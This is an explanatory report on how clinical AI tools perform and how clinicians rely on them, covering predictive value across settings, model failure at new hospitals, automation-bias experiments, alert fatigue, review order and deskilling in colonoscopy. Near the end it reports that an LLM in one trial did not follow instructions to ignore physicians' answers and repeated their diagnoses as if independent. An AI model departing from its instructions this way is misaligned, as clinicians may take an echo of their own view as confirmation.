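| Positive predictive value | 90 ÷ 180 = 50% | 9 ÷ 108 = 8.3% |

The number of real cases falls by nine tenths between the specialist clinic and general practice, but the number of false alarms barely changes. The share of flags that are correct therefore drops from one in two to one in 12.

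If each flag takes a clinician 15 minutes to follow up, the specialist clinic spends 45 hours to find 90 cases, or half an hour per case. The general practice spends 27 hours to find 9, or three hours per case. A family doctor may also be less able than a specialist to tell which flags are false, so she may refer all 108 flagged patients.

A single accuracy figure would hide the problem, because if "accuracy" means the share of all results that are correct, the tool scores 90% in both places (90 + 810 correct results out of 1,000 in the clinic, and 9 + 891 in the practice). A useless program that labelled every patient healthy would score 99% in the practice. A card is much more helpful if it gives sensitivity, specificity and the proportion of test patients who had the disease. The family doctor can use the first two figures to work out the positive predictive value for her own patients,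 and she can see from the third that the manufacturer's positive predictive value may not apply to them.

The problem is hard to fix by improving the tool. For half of its flags to be correct in general practice while it still catches 9 of the 10 cases, the tool could raise only 9 false alarms among 990 healthy patients, a specificity of about 99.1%.

The example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but they may not. Specialists tend to see patients whose disease is advanced enough that another doctor has already noticed something, while family doctors see more early cases, which can be harder to detect. If sensitivity fell to 70% in general practice, the tool would catch 7 cases and raise the same 99 false alarms, so only 6.6% of its flags would be correct.

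### The same tool in another hospital

A tool that works at one hospital can also fail at another with similar patients. In Healthcare Innovation's *AI at the Bedside* (2026), two lawyers warn that FDA clearance does not guarantee that a tool will perform consistently across clinical settings.

In a well-known example, a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the explanation given by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that the model had learned features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease.

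A made-up example shows how a model can score well without learning anything about lungs. A hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them from patients with pneumonia. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, whose images look slightly different. Of the 200 portable images, 160 show pneumonia, compared with only 40 of the other 800. A model that flagged every portable image would catch 160 of the 200 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 80%. It would also correctly clear 760 of the 800 patients without pneumonia, a specificity of 95%.

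If the developers test the model on more images from the same hospital, it will do just as well. But it may be sold to a second hospital, where staff use the portable machine for one patient in five, whether or not they suspect pneumonia. There, the model will flag 20% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, so its flags will carry no information about who has pneumonia.

A clinician at the second hospital would see no warning on the screen. A radiologist might notice that flagged lungs look clear, but a family doctor who can't read the X-ray has no way to tell. It would help both of them most to know whether anyone had tested the model at a hospital that did not supply its training data. But 82% of FDA summaries give no test locations, so they often couldn't find that out from the public record.

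Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, supplied a sepsis model that performed poorly in an external validation published by Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021. An external validation tests a model on patients whose data the developers did not use to build it. According to Lunde, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would send alerts for 180 patients, of whom 23 would have sepsis, and it would miss the other 47 patients with sepsis. About seven in eight alerts would be false, and a nurse still couldn't assume that a patient without an alert didn't have sepsis.

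These results are out of date, and a hospital shouldn't use them to rate the version it runs today. Federal policy on such models has also changed since then. The FDA's 2026 guidance puts sepsis alarms under active oversight, but electronic health record vendors will no longer have to supply model cards with them. The FDA has also asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices after they are sold, but Craige describes that work as preliminary.

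A tool's accuracy can change even in a hospital where it once worked well, a problem known as performance drift. Suppose doctors in an emergency department order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient, and a sepsis model has learned to assign a higher risk when the test is ordered. If the department starts testing everyone on arrival, the model will raise more false alarms even though its software has not changed.

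Some problems become apparent soon after hospitals begin using a device. Lunde and co-authors cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had been subject to recalls, and nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance. These figures don't show how often accuracy fails, because manufacturers recall devices for many other reasons and some failures go unnoticed.

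## Why clinicians accept wrong advice from a device

When a device performs worse in a new hospital, its screen looks the same as before, so patients depend on a clinician to notice when an output is wrong. Researchers have tested how well clinicians do this by giving them some advice that the researchers knew was wrong. Clinicians accepted it much more often in some experiments than in others, partly because researchers counted acceptance in different ways.

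### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the 50 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms and very experienced ones for 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

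When the tool's suggestions were correct, the two groups performed almost equally well. A department head who looked only at those cases might conclude that the tool had made her junior radiologists as good as her senior ones.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The higher figures come from readings with correct suggestions, not from unaided readings, so part of the drop may be the loss of useful help. The researchers also made up the suggestions instead of using real AI. Real software tends to fail on particular kinds of image, and its errors may be easier or harder to spot than invented ones. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate. That doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because frequent errors give radiologists more reason to be suspicious than rare ones do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review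 of AI and clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than firm findings.

The accuracy figures also don't show why a radiologist chose the wrong category. She may have recognised the right one and then deferred to the advice, which is automation bias, or she may have had no firm view. Researchers have to record her answer before she sees the advice to tell the difference.

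### Measuring who changes their mind

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, an August 2026 preprint, Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied 46 physicians who work in dermatology. They built an LLM assistant called CORA, which answers questions by searching medical guidelines and a textbook, and displays the passages it used.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, she first gave her own answer. Then she saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, she kept or changed her answer. The study invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

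Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened in each situation:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong |
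| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | All 44 stayed wrong |

Chanda and colleagues calculated two rates from the cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of decisions in which a physician who was wrong adopted CORA's right answer: 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which a physician who was right kept her answer although CORA was wrong: 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%.

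A physician who took all of CORA's right advice and resisted all of its wrong advice would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. One who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored CORA would score the reverse. The physicians in the study took right advice about two times in three and resisted wrong advice about as often.

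CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians scored 5 points lower, so they would have done better by copying it every time than they did by using their judgement. A supervisor who always recognised which of the two was right would have reached 94%, more than 6 points above CORA, because both were wrong in only 44 decisions.

These results don't justify removing the physician. The questions had fixed answer options, and the researchers used only those for which CORA had rated its sources sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. CORA might do much worse with a real patient whose problem the guidelines don't cover.

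### When the gains outweigh the harm

The two rates can't show by themselves whether a tool helps, because that also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Let *a* be the share of decisions in which the clinician is wrong and the tool is right, *b* the share in which the clinician is right and the tool is wrong, and *c* the share in which both are right. Then:

Accuracy without the tool = *c* + *b*

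Accuracy with the tool = *c* + *a* × (share of correct advice adopted) + *b* × (1 − share of correct judgements abandoned)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

Net change = *a* × (share of correct advice adopted) − *b* × (share of correct judgements abandoned)

The formula assumes that clinicians don't abandon a right answer when the tool agrees with it, or correct a wrong answer when the tool is also wrong.

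In the CORA experiment, *a* was 171/736, or 23.2%, and *b* was 48/736, or 6.5%. Physicians adopted the correct advice in 64.3% of the *a* cases and abandoned their own correct judgement in 35.4% of the *b* cases, so the net gain was 23.2 × 0.643 − 6.5 × 0.354, or about 12.6 percentage points. The formula leaves out six decisions in which physicians dropped a right answer that CORA had also given. Including them lowers the gain by 0.8 points, to the reported 11.8.

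At these rates, the benefit disappears when *b* is more than about 1.8 times *a* (0.643 ÷ 0.354). In the experiment, *b* was only about 0.3 times *a*, well below that threshold, so the physicians benefited overall even though they were occasionally misled.

An expert can cross that line with a fairly good tool. Suppose a specialist gets 95 of every 100 cases right by herself and uses a tool that gets 88 right. The tool is right in 4 of the 5 cases she gets wrong, so *a* is 4%. It is wrong in 11 of the 95 cases she gets right, so *b* is 11%, nearly three times *a*. If she adopts and abandons answers at the same rates as the physicians in the CORA experiment, her accuracy falls by 1.3 percentage points, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the tool as 88% accurate.

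The formula can also put an upper limit on the harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification* (2020) reports an experiment in which dermatologists were wrong and the classifier was right in 27% of cases. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 46% of those cases, which alone would raise their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. They were right and the classifier was wrong in 10% of cases. Even if they had abandoned all of those right answers, their accuracy would have been about 2 points higher with the classifier than without it.

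A recent trial in lung pathology shows how a low rate of harm can be misleading. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Half of them started with the AI. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. Out of 5,264 readings with the AI, the researchers counted only 12 (0.2%) in which a pathologist who had been right without the AI adopted its wrong answer.

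That result is weak evidence of resistance to wrong advice, because the AI gave a wrong answer in only 120 readings. In 86 of those, the pathologist was also wrong without it. In the other 34, the pathologist was right without the AI but gave up the right diagnosis in 12 (35%) after seeing its answer. In the CORA experiment, physicians abandoned 17 of 48 right answers, also 35%. With numbers this small, the match may be a coincidence, but there is no sign that the pathologists resisted wrong advice better than the physicians did. The AI did little harm mainly because it was right 97.7% of the time.

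Some of the 12 reversals may not have been caused by the AI, since a pathologist can read the same slide differently a month later. In another 20 readings, pathologists were right without the AI and wrong with it, although its answer was correct.

The result depends on the AI staying as accurate as it was in the trial. At another hospital, the AI might be wrong in 20% of the cases that pathologists diagnose correctly. If the pathologists still abandoned 35% of their correct diagnoses when it disagreed, 7 of every 100 correct diagnoses would become wrong.

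### Explanations and citations

Developers often try to help clinicians catch errors by showing the reasons for an output. An image tool may use a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced its result, and an LLM may cite sources. US rules on decision-support software rely on the same idea.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether heatmaps explaining a model's predictions protect clinicians from its errors. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some cases came with predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia when the patient was 80 or older. Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with predictions from a biased model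 and by 9.1 points when they also saw its heatmaps. The difference of about 2 points was small enough to be due to chance, so the heatmaps did not undo the harm.

Clinicians may accept wrong advice because a heatmap shows where the model found something, but not what it found or whether that matters. A clinician without expertise in AI may not realise that a bright patch over a patient's shoulder is a sign of a faulty model. A patch over the lung may reassure the clinician even when the diagnosis is wrong.

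*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a model that did well on images from its original dataset but was right for only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital in Australia. The researchers showed the model's diagnoses, with heatmaps of the image areas that influenced them, to 40 radiographers and 54 students who were looking for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. This feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong. It also failed to improve the students' accuracy when the X-ray showed an abnormality. The heatmaps were therefore not enough to protect people from the model's mistakes.

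A citation seems easier to check than a heatmap, because the clinician can read the passage. In the CORA experiment, though, the physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the answer:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after being wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
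| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians almost always kept their own correct answer. When a citation did seem to support it, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Most of the benefit also came with supportive citations, which accompanied 93 of the 110 corrections. But these citations left less room for error, because the tool stops helping once *b* is about 1.2 times *a* with a supportive citation, compared with about 4.3 times without one.

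The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. Among questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can be on the right topic without proving the answer. For example, an LLM might recommend doxycycline, an antibiotic, for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cite a real guideline that recommends it for rosacea. Doctors usually avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, but the cited passage doesn't mention this, so the physician has to notice the omission to catch the error.

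The 8 in 23 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The direction of influence is also unclear, because physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to call a citation supportive. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so they can't tell whether the citations helped or hurt physicians' performance. They propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately, which would settle the question.

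Other research suggests that the mere presence of evidence may persuade people. Chanda and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which citations raised trust in LLM answers even when the researchers had picked them at random, although the participants weren't medical experts. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to compare LLM outputs on 315 cases. In 84% of cases, the physicians preferred the reasoning of a model that displayed its searches and other tool use, but they also ranked some of its wrong answers highest. The rankings show what earned the physicians' trust, but not how they would have treated patients.

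The FDA's condition that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation is still useful, because without it she couldn't check the recommendation at all. But the CORA physicians had the relevant passages in front of them, with the important sentences highlighted, and were explicitly told to judge each one. A doctor in a clinic usually has less help and may not open the citation.

### Clinicians who ignore advice, and nurses who accept half the errors

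Some groups of clinicians rely little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers. Right advice raised their accuracy by 3% and wrong advice lowered it by 7%. Overall, their accuracy rose by only one or two points, from 63%.

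This is reassuring if the main concern is automation bias, but these dermatologists still got more than a third of the cases wrong, and the AI helped them very little. Ignoring good advice also harms patients. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an older LLM, scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A pilot study of 59 nurses and 9 physicians, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), gave a very different result. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation was correct and won or lost points. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%)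 and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%).

The nurses had some sense of which recommendations were wrong. Before they learned the answer, they trusted the wrong ones about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet they accepted half of the wrong ones. One possible reason is that doubting a recommendation takes little effort, but to reject it with confidence a nurse needs a better idea of what is wrong with the patient. The researchers caution that their averages don't prove that any individual nurse recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

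The 50% figure is not an estimate of what happens on a ward. The researchers made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong on purpose, so the AI was wrong more often than right. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences. In half of the sessions each case had a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. The task was also unusual for nurses, who less often decide on a diagnosis and treatment.

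These two experiments don't show that nurses are more gullible than dermatologists. The dermatologists worked in their own field and answered before they saw the advice. The nurses and physicians in the pilot never recorded an answer of their own, so the two reliance rates can't be calculated for the pilot. Some of the 374 acceptances may have come from people who had no better answer, and others from people who abandoned a right one.

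### Why junior and non-specialist users have more at stake

A tool can be more useful to someone who makes more mistakes. In the lung pathology trial, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points with the AI and senior ones gained 4.4. In the formula, the juniors had a larger *a* because they were wrong more often in cases that the AI got right.

Clinicians who need a device because they lack knowledge are also less able to spot its errors. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested this with 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. The participants looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and decided whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs again with made-up AI probabilities, which pointed to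 the right diagnosis for 18 images and the wrong one for 3. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to a reported 75%, although the researchers' table of decisions implies 70%.

For the three images with wrong advice, accuracy fell in every group:

| Participants | Without AI | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
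| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

Wrong suggestions from the AI lowered the accuracy of the most experienced doctors by 20 points, slightly more than the students' 18. Hedman and colleagues nonetheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors, because their ratio for measuring automation bias was 0.9 for this group and 1.4 for the students, where a value above 1 means that the AI misleads people. Experience helped in that these doctors started with higher accuracy and kept a larger share of their right answers. Across all groups, participants abandoned a right diagnosis in 174 of the 322 cases where they had one and the AI disagreed.

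These results come from only three images, which participants found harder than the rest even without AI. A doctor in a clinic could also examine the child and test how well the eardrum moves. Still, the pattern agrees with the mammography experiment, where very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones but still followed many of them. The dermatologists are a partial exception, since Küper and colleagues found no significant difference in improvement between early-career and more experienced dermatologists, perhaps because even the newer ones had trained in the field.

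Years of practice may matter less than knowledge of the particular task. A family doctor with 20 years' experience can be a beginner at reading skin lesions. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights and Factors to Prevent the Passive Adherence of GPs*, Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) studied general practitioners, or family doctors, who used an AI tool for skin lesions. On average, the doctors rated their confidence in dermatology at 51.5 out of 100 and their trust in AI support at 61.2%. A doctor who trusts a tool more than her own reading has little reason to keep her answer when the two disagree.

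Deferring to the tool is often sensible for such a doctor. Take the specialist who gets 95 of 100 cases right and a family doctor who gets 60 right. Suppose the specialist is self-reliant, and switches to the tool's answer in 30% of the cases where she is wrong and the tool is right, and in 10% of the cases where she is right and the tool is wrong. The family doctor can't easily tell good advice from bad, so she goes along with the tool in 80% of disagreements, whichever of them is right. The table compares their results when the tool gets 88 of 100 cases right and when it gets only 50 right, for instance because it doesn't suit the hospital's patients. All the inputs are illustrative.

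| User | Tool's accuracy | *a* | *b* | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 88% | 4% | 11% | +0.1 points |
| Family doctor | 88% | 34% | 6% | +22.4 points |
| Specialist | 50% | 2% | 47% | −4.1 points |
| Family doctor | 50% | 15% | 25% | −8.0 points |

The family doctor gains far more from the good tool and loses about twice as much from the bad one. The specialist is safer only because she is willing to disagree with the tool. If she abandoned 35% of her right answers, as the physicians in the CORA experiment did, and adopted correct advice at their rate, she would lose about 15 points with the bad tool. She would lose more than the family doctor because she has more right answers to give up.

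If the family doctor becomes more sceptical of everything, she loses some of the 22 points the good tool offers. Training may not protect her from the bad one, since Sánchez notes that wrong advice from an LLM misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. She needs to know whether the tool is performing at 88% or 50% on her patients, and she can't find that out from a single case.

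## How attention and skill weaken in routine use

A clinician who uses an AI tool every day sees far more of its outputs than a volunteer in an experiment, and nearly all of them are right. Each correct output she checks gives her less reason to check the next one. Over time, she may also lose some of the skill that checking requires.

### Why checking declines

Psychologists attribute automation complacency mainly to how people divide their attention, rather than to a character flaw. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research, much of it on simulated flying. In a typical experiment, an automated system monitored the aircraft's engines. Volunteers missed many of the system's failures when they also had to steer by hand, but caught most of them when watching the engines was their only job. They also missed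 more failures if the system had been consistently reliable than if its reliability kept changing.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. Both experts and novices were prone to it, and practice alone didn't remove it. On this account, the family doctor described earlier makes an understandable choice when she comes to sign her AI scribe's notes at a glance, because her patient needs her attention more than the notes do, and the notes are nearly always right.

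### Thirty outputs a day

A rough calculation shows what careful checking costs. Its assumptions are illustrative:

- A clinician receives 30 AI outputs a day and works five days a week, 46 weeks a year.
- 2% of the outputs are wrong in a way that matters.
- She needs one minute to check each output properly.

She spends 30 minutes a day on checking, or two and a half hours a week. In that week she sees 150 outputs, and three of them are wrong. The number that get past her depends on the share she detects:

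| Errors she detects | Caught each week | Missed each week | Missed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 14 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 41 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 69 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 110 |

Even if she catches 90% of errors, she does 56 minutes of checking for each one she catches. If errors occur at random, 55% of her working days have no errors to find (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55).

Suppose she starts to skim, taking 30 seconds per output, and her detection rate falls from 90% to 70%. She notices the 15 minutes she gains every day, but probably not the additional error that gets through about every eight working days.

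A more accurate tool may not reduce the number of errors she misses. If only 0.5% of outputs were wrong, she would face 0.75 errors a week instead of three. But if she trusted this tool more and caught only half of its errors, she would miss 0.375 a week, slightly more than the 0.3 she missed when she checked the less accurate tool carefully.

It is hard to know which row of the table describes real clinicians. In the planted-error experiments described earlier, between 14% and 52% of the advice was wrong. Errors that frequent can put people on their guard, and people who search images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants also usually have no other patients to think about, so they may catch more errors than they would at work. But they may also catch fewer, because they can't examine the patient or look up an old scan, may have known the tool for only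 a few minutes, and harm nobody by being careless. There is no reason to expect these influences to cancel out.

### Alarms and the nurses who answer them

Unlike a draft note, an alarm interrupts other work. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) write that frequent false alarms erode clinicians' trust and make them less responsive, a problem known as alert fatigue.

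At its 2021 rates, the Epic sepsis model described earlier would send alerts for 180 of every 1,000 patients, about 23 of whom would have sepsis. If a nurse takes 10 minutes to reassess each flagged patient, the alerts require 30 hours of work, or 78 minutes for each flagged patient who has sepsis. Meanwhile, other patients wait for medicines, pain relief or help to the bathroom.

A hospital can measure the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss, but it is difficult to interpret. In this example, 157 of the 180 alerts are false, so a nurse with perfect judgement would dismiss 87% of the alerts. An exhausted nurse who dismissed 87% at random would have the same override rate, but she would dismiss the alerts for about 20 of the 23 patients with sepsis. To tell the two nurses apart, the hospital has to find out what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

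Some hospitals have changed who receives the alarm. A review by Nguyen and colleagues describes how Sepsis Watch, the Duke model, can send its results to a nurse on a rapid response team, who reviews them and calls for help if necessary. Patients received antibiotics sooner this way. The review also describes a programme in five US emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations. The share of sepsis patients who received all the care required by a federal quality measure rose from 68.4% to 78.3%.

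These results fit the attention theory, because responding to possible sepsis was a defined part of the nurses' job. But the software arrived together with a new way of working, so the results don't show what the alarms would have achieved on their own. Both results also measure how quickly or completely staff delivered care. Nguyen and colleagues report that evidence on patients' outcomes after hospitals deploy AI in intensive care is still scarce.

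Not every hospital can assign a nurse to each tool. In a panel discussion reported by Becker's Health IT (2026), Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, said that people are "terrible at vigilance" of algorithms and that there are too few people to do the checking. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that physicians won't check every AI summary and citation, and that a human check isn't always necessary. These are opinions, not measurements, but both executives are responsible for technology in large hospital systems.

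Alerts also create work beyond checking them. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI in bowel examinations, reports that AI made each inspection nine seconds longer and led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a usually harmless kind of growth. The extra time hardly matters, but doctors have to remove the additional polyps and laboratories have to examine them, probably without preventing any cancers.

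### When several tools respond to one patient

As hospitals add tools, more patients will set off at least one false alarm. If five tools each raise a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, and their mistakes are unrelated, 41% of healthy patients will set off at least one.

Two alarms for the same patient seem more convincing than one, but that depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose a nurse looks after patients of whom 5% are developing sepsis. Two tools each catch 80% of those cases and raise false alarms for 10% of the other patients:

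| What the nurse sees | Chance that the patient has sepsis |
|---|---|
| One tool alone raises an alarm | 30% |
| Both raise an alarm, and their mistakes are unrelated | 77% |
| Both raise an alarm, and they always do so together | 30% |
| One raises an alarm and the other doesn't, and their mistakes are unrelated | 9% |

Two risk scores that use the same heart rate and blood pressure readings will often be wrong at the same time. A loose sensor can set off both alarms, and the nurse may count one faulty reading as two pieces of evidence. She can tell whether the second alarm adds anything only if she knows which inputs the scores share, and the alarms don't show this.

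The nurse learns little when the tools disagree. If only one tool raises an alarm, the chance of sepsis in the table is 9%, not far above the 5% she would assume with no tools, so she still has to examine the patient.

Two tools can appear to disagree because they check for different things. Software that looks only for blocked brain arteries will not flag a bleed, so the missing flag doesn't contradict another tool's warning of one. A tool may also show no alert because it never received the patient's data.

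A manufacturer could spare the clinician these conflicts by combining several opinions into one. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), LLMs played different medical specialists, gave separate opinions on difficult cases, and then revised a joint report. The structured joint reports scored higher than one specialist role's initial opinion. Another LLM, calibrated against physicians' ratings, assigned the scores, and the study didn't test clinicians who used the reports. Bokov and colleagues also warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority opinion. A clinician who sees only the joint report might never learn that one of the models had disagreed.

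### Who looks first

The order in which the clinician and the AI assess a case can change the result. If the AI goes first, the clinician saves time but may find it harder to think of other possibilities, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If she goes first, she can compare her own opinion with the AI's. A hospital can arrange this by using the AI as a second reader, which shows her anything she may have missed only after she finishes her own reading.

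Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested AI as a second reader with 231 doctors who work in Turkish emergency departments. Each doctor read 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. They first answered whether they saw one, then saw the AI's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan. For X-rays with a small, subtle pneumothorax, doctors answered "no" 339 times. After seeing the markings, they chose to order a CT in 211 of those cases (62%) and decided against it in the other 128.

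The experiment can't show how doctors respond when the AI is wrong, because it used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, a far higher share than a doctor would see in an ordinary shift. About 30% of the answers were inconsistent, such as when a doctor said she saw a pneumothorax and then said the AI had made her drop the CT.

A randomised trial compared AI first with clinician first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to complete in an hour. Almost all of them worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. The researchers built the AI system by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions, and assigned physicians to one of two groups:

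- In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and saw the AI's analysis before they wrote their own.
- In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical references. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis, and kept or changed what they had written.

In both groups, the AI could also produce a comparison that showed where its answer matched or differed from the physician's, with criticism of each suggested diagnosis. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them, using a 19-point scale that covered possible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and next steps.

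| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician-first group, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Clinician-first group, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than physicians who had only ordinary resources. Their scores differed from each other by about 3 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient.

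That doesn't make it safer to consult the AI first. The AI scored well above the unaided physicians, so following it more closely would probably raise their scores, but following a worse tool could lower them. Everett and colleagues didn't plant wrong answers to test this. Their 75% baseline also comes from the clinician-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from reviewing the case a second time.

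Among the physicians who answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. They averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds after excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. Over 20 cases, that adds up to about half an hour, which may be enough to make a busy doctor look at the AI's answer first.

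The trial also found that the AI's second opinion wasn't fully independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. The model didn't always follow its instructions to ignore the physician's answers. A doctor who enters her own diagnosis and then finds it on the AI's list may take this as confirmation when the AI has only repeated her opinion. She can avoid this by writing down her diagnosis and giving the AI only the facts of the case.

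### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after working with automation. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists inspect the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the live video. A common measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

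Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unaided ones from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies done with it at each centre. The 19 endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

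| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found 6 cancers in the earlier period and 8 in the later one. The decline therefore didn't clearly extend to the most dangerous growths, but there were too few of these for a reliable comparison.

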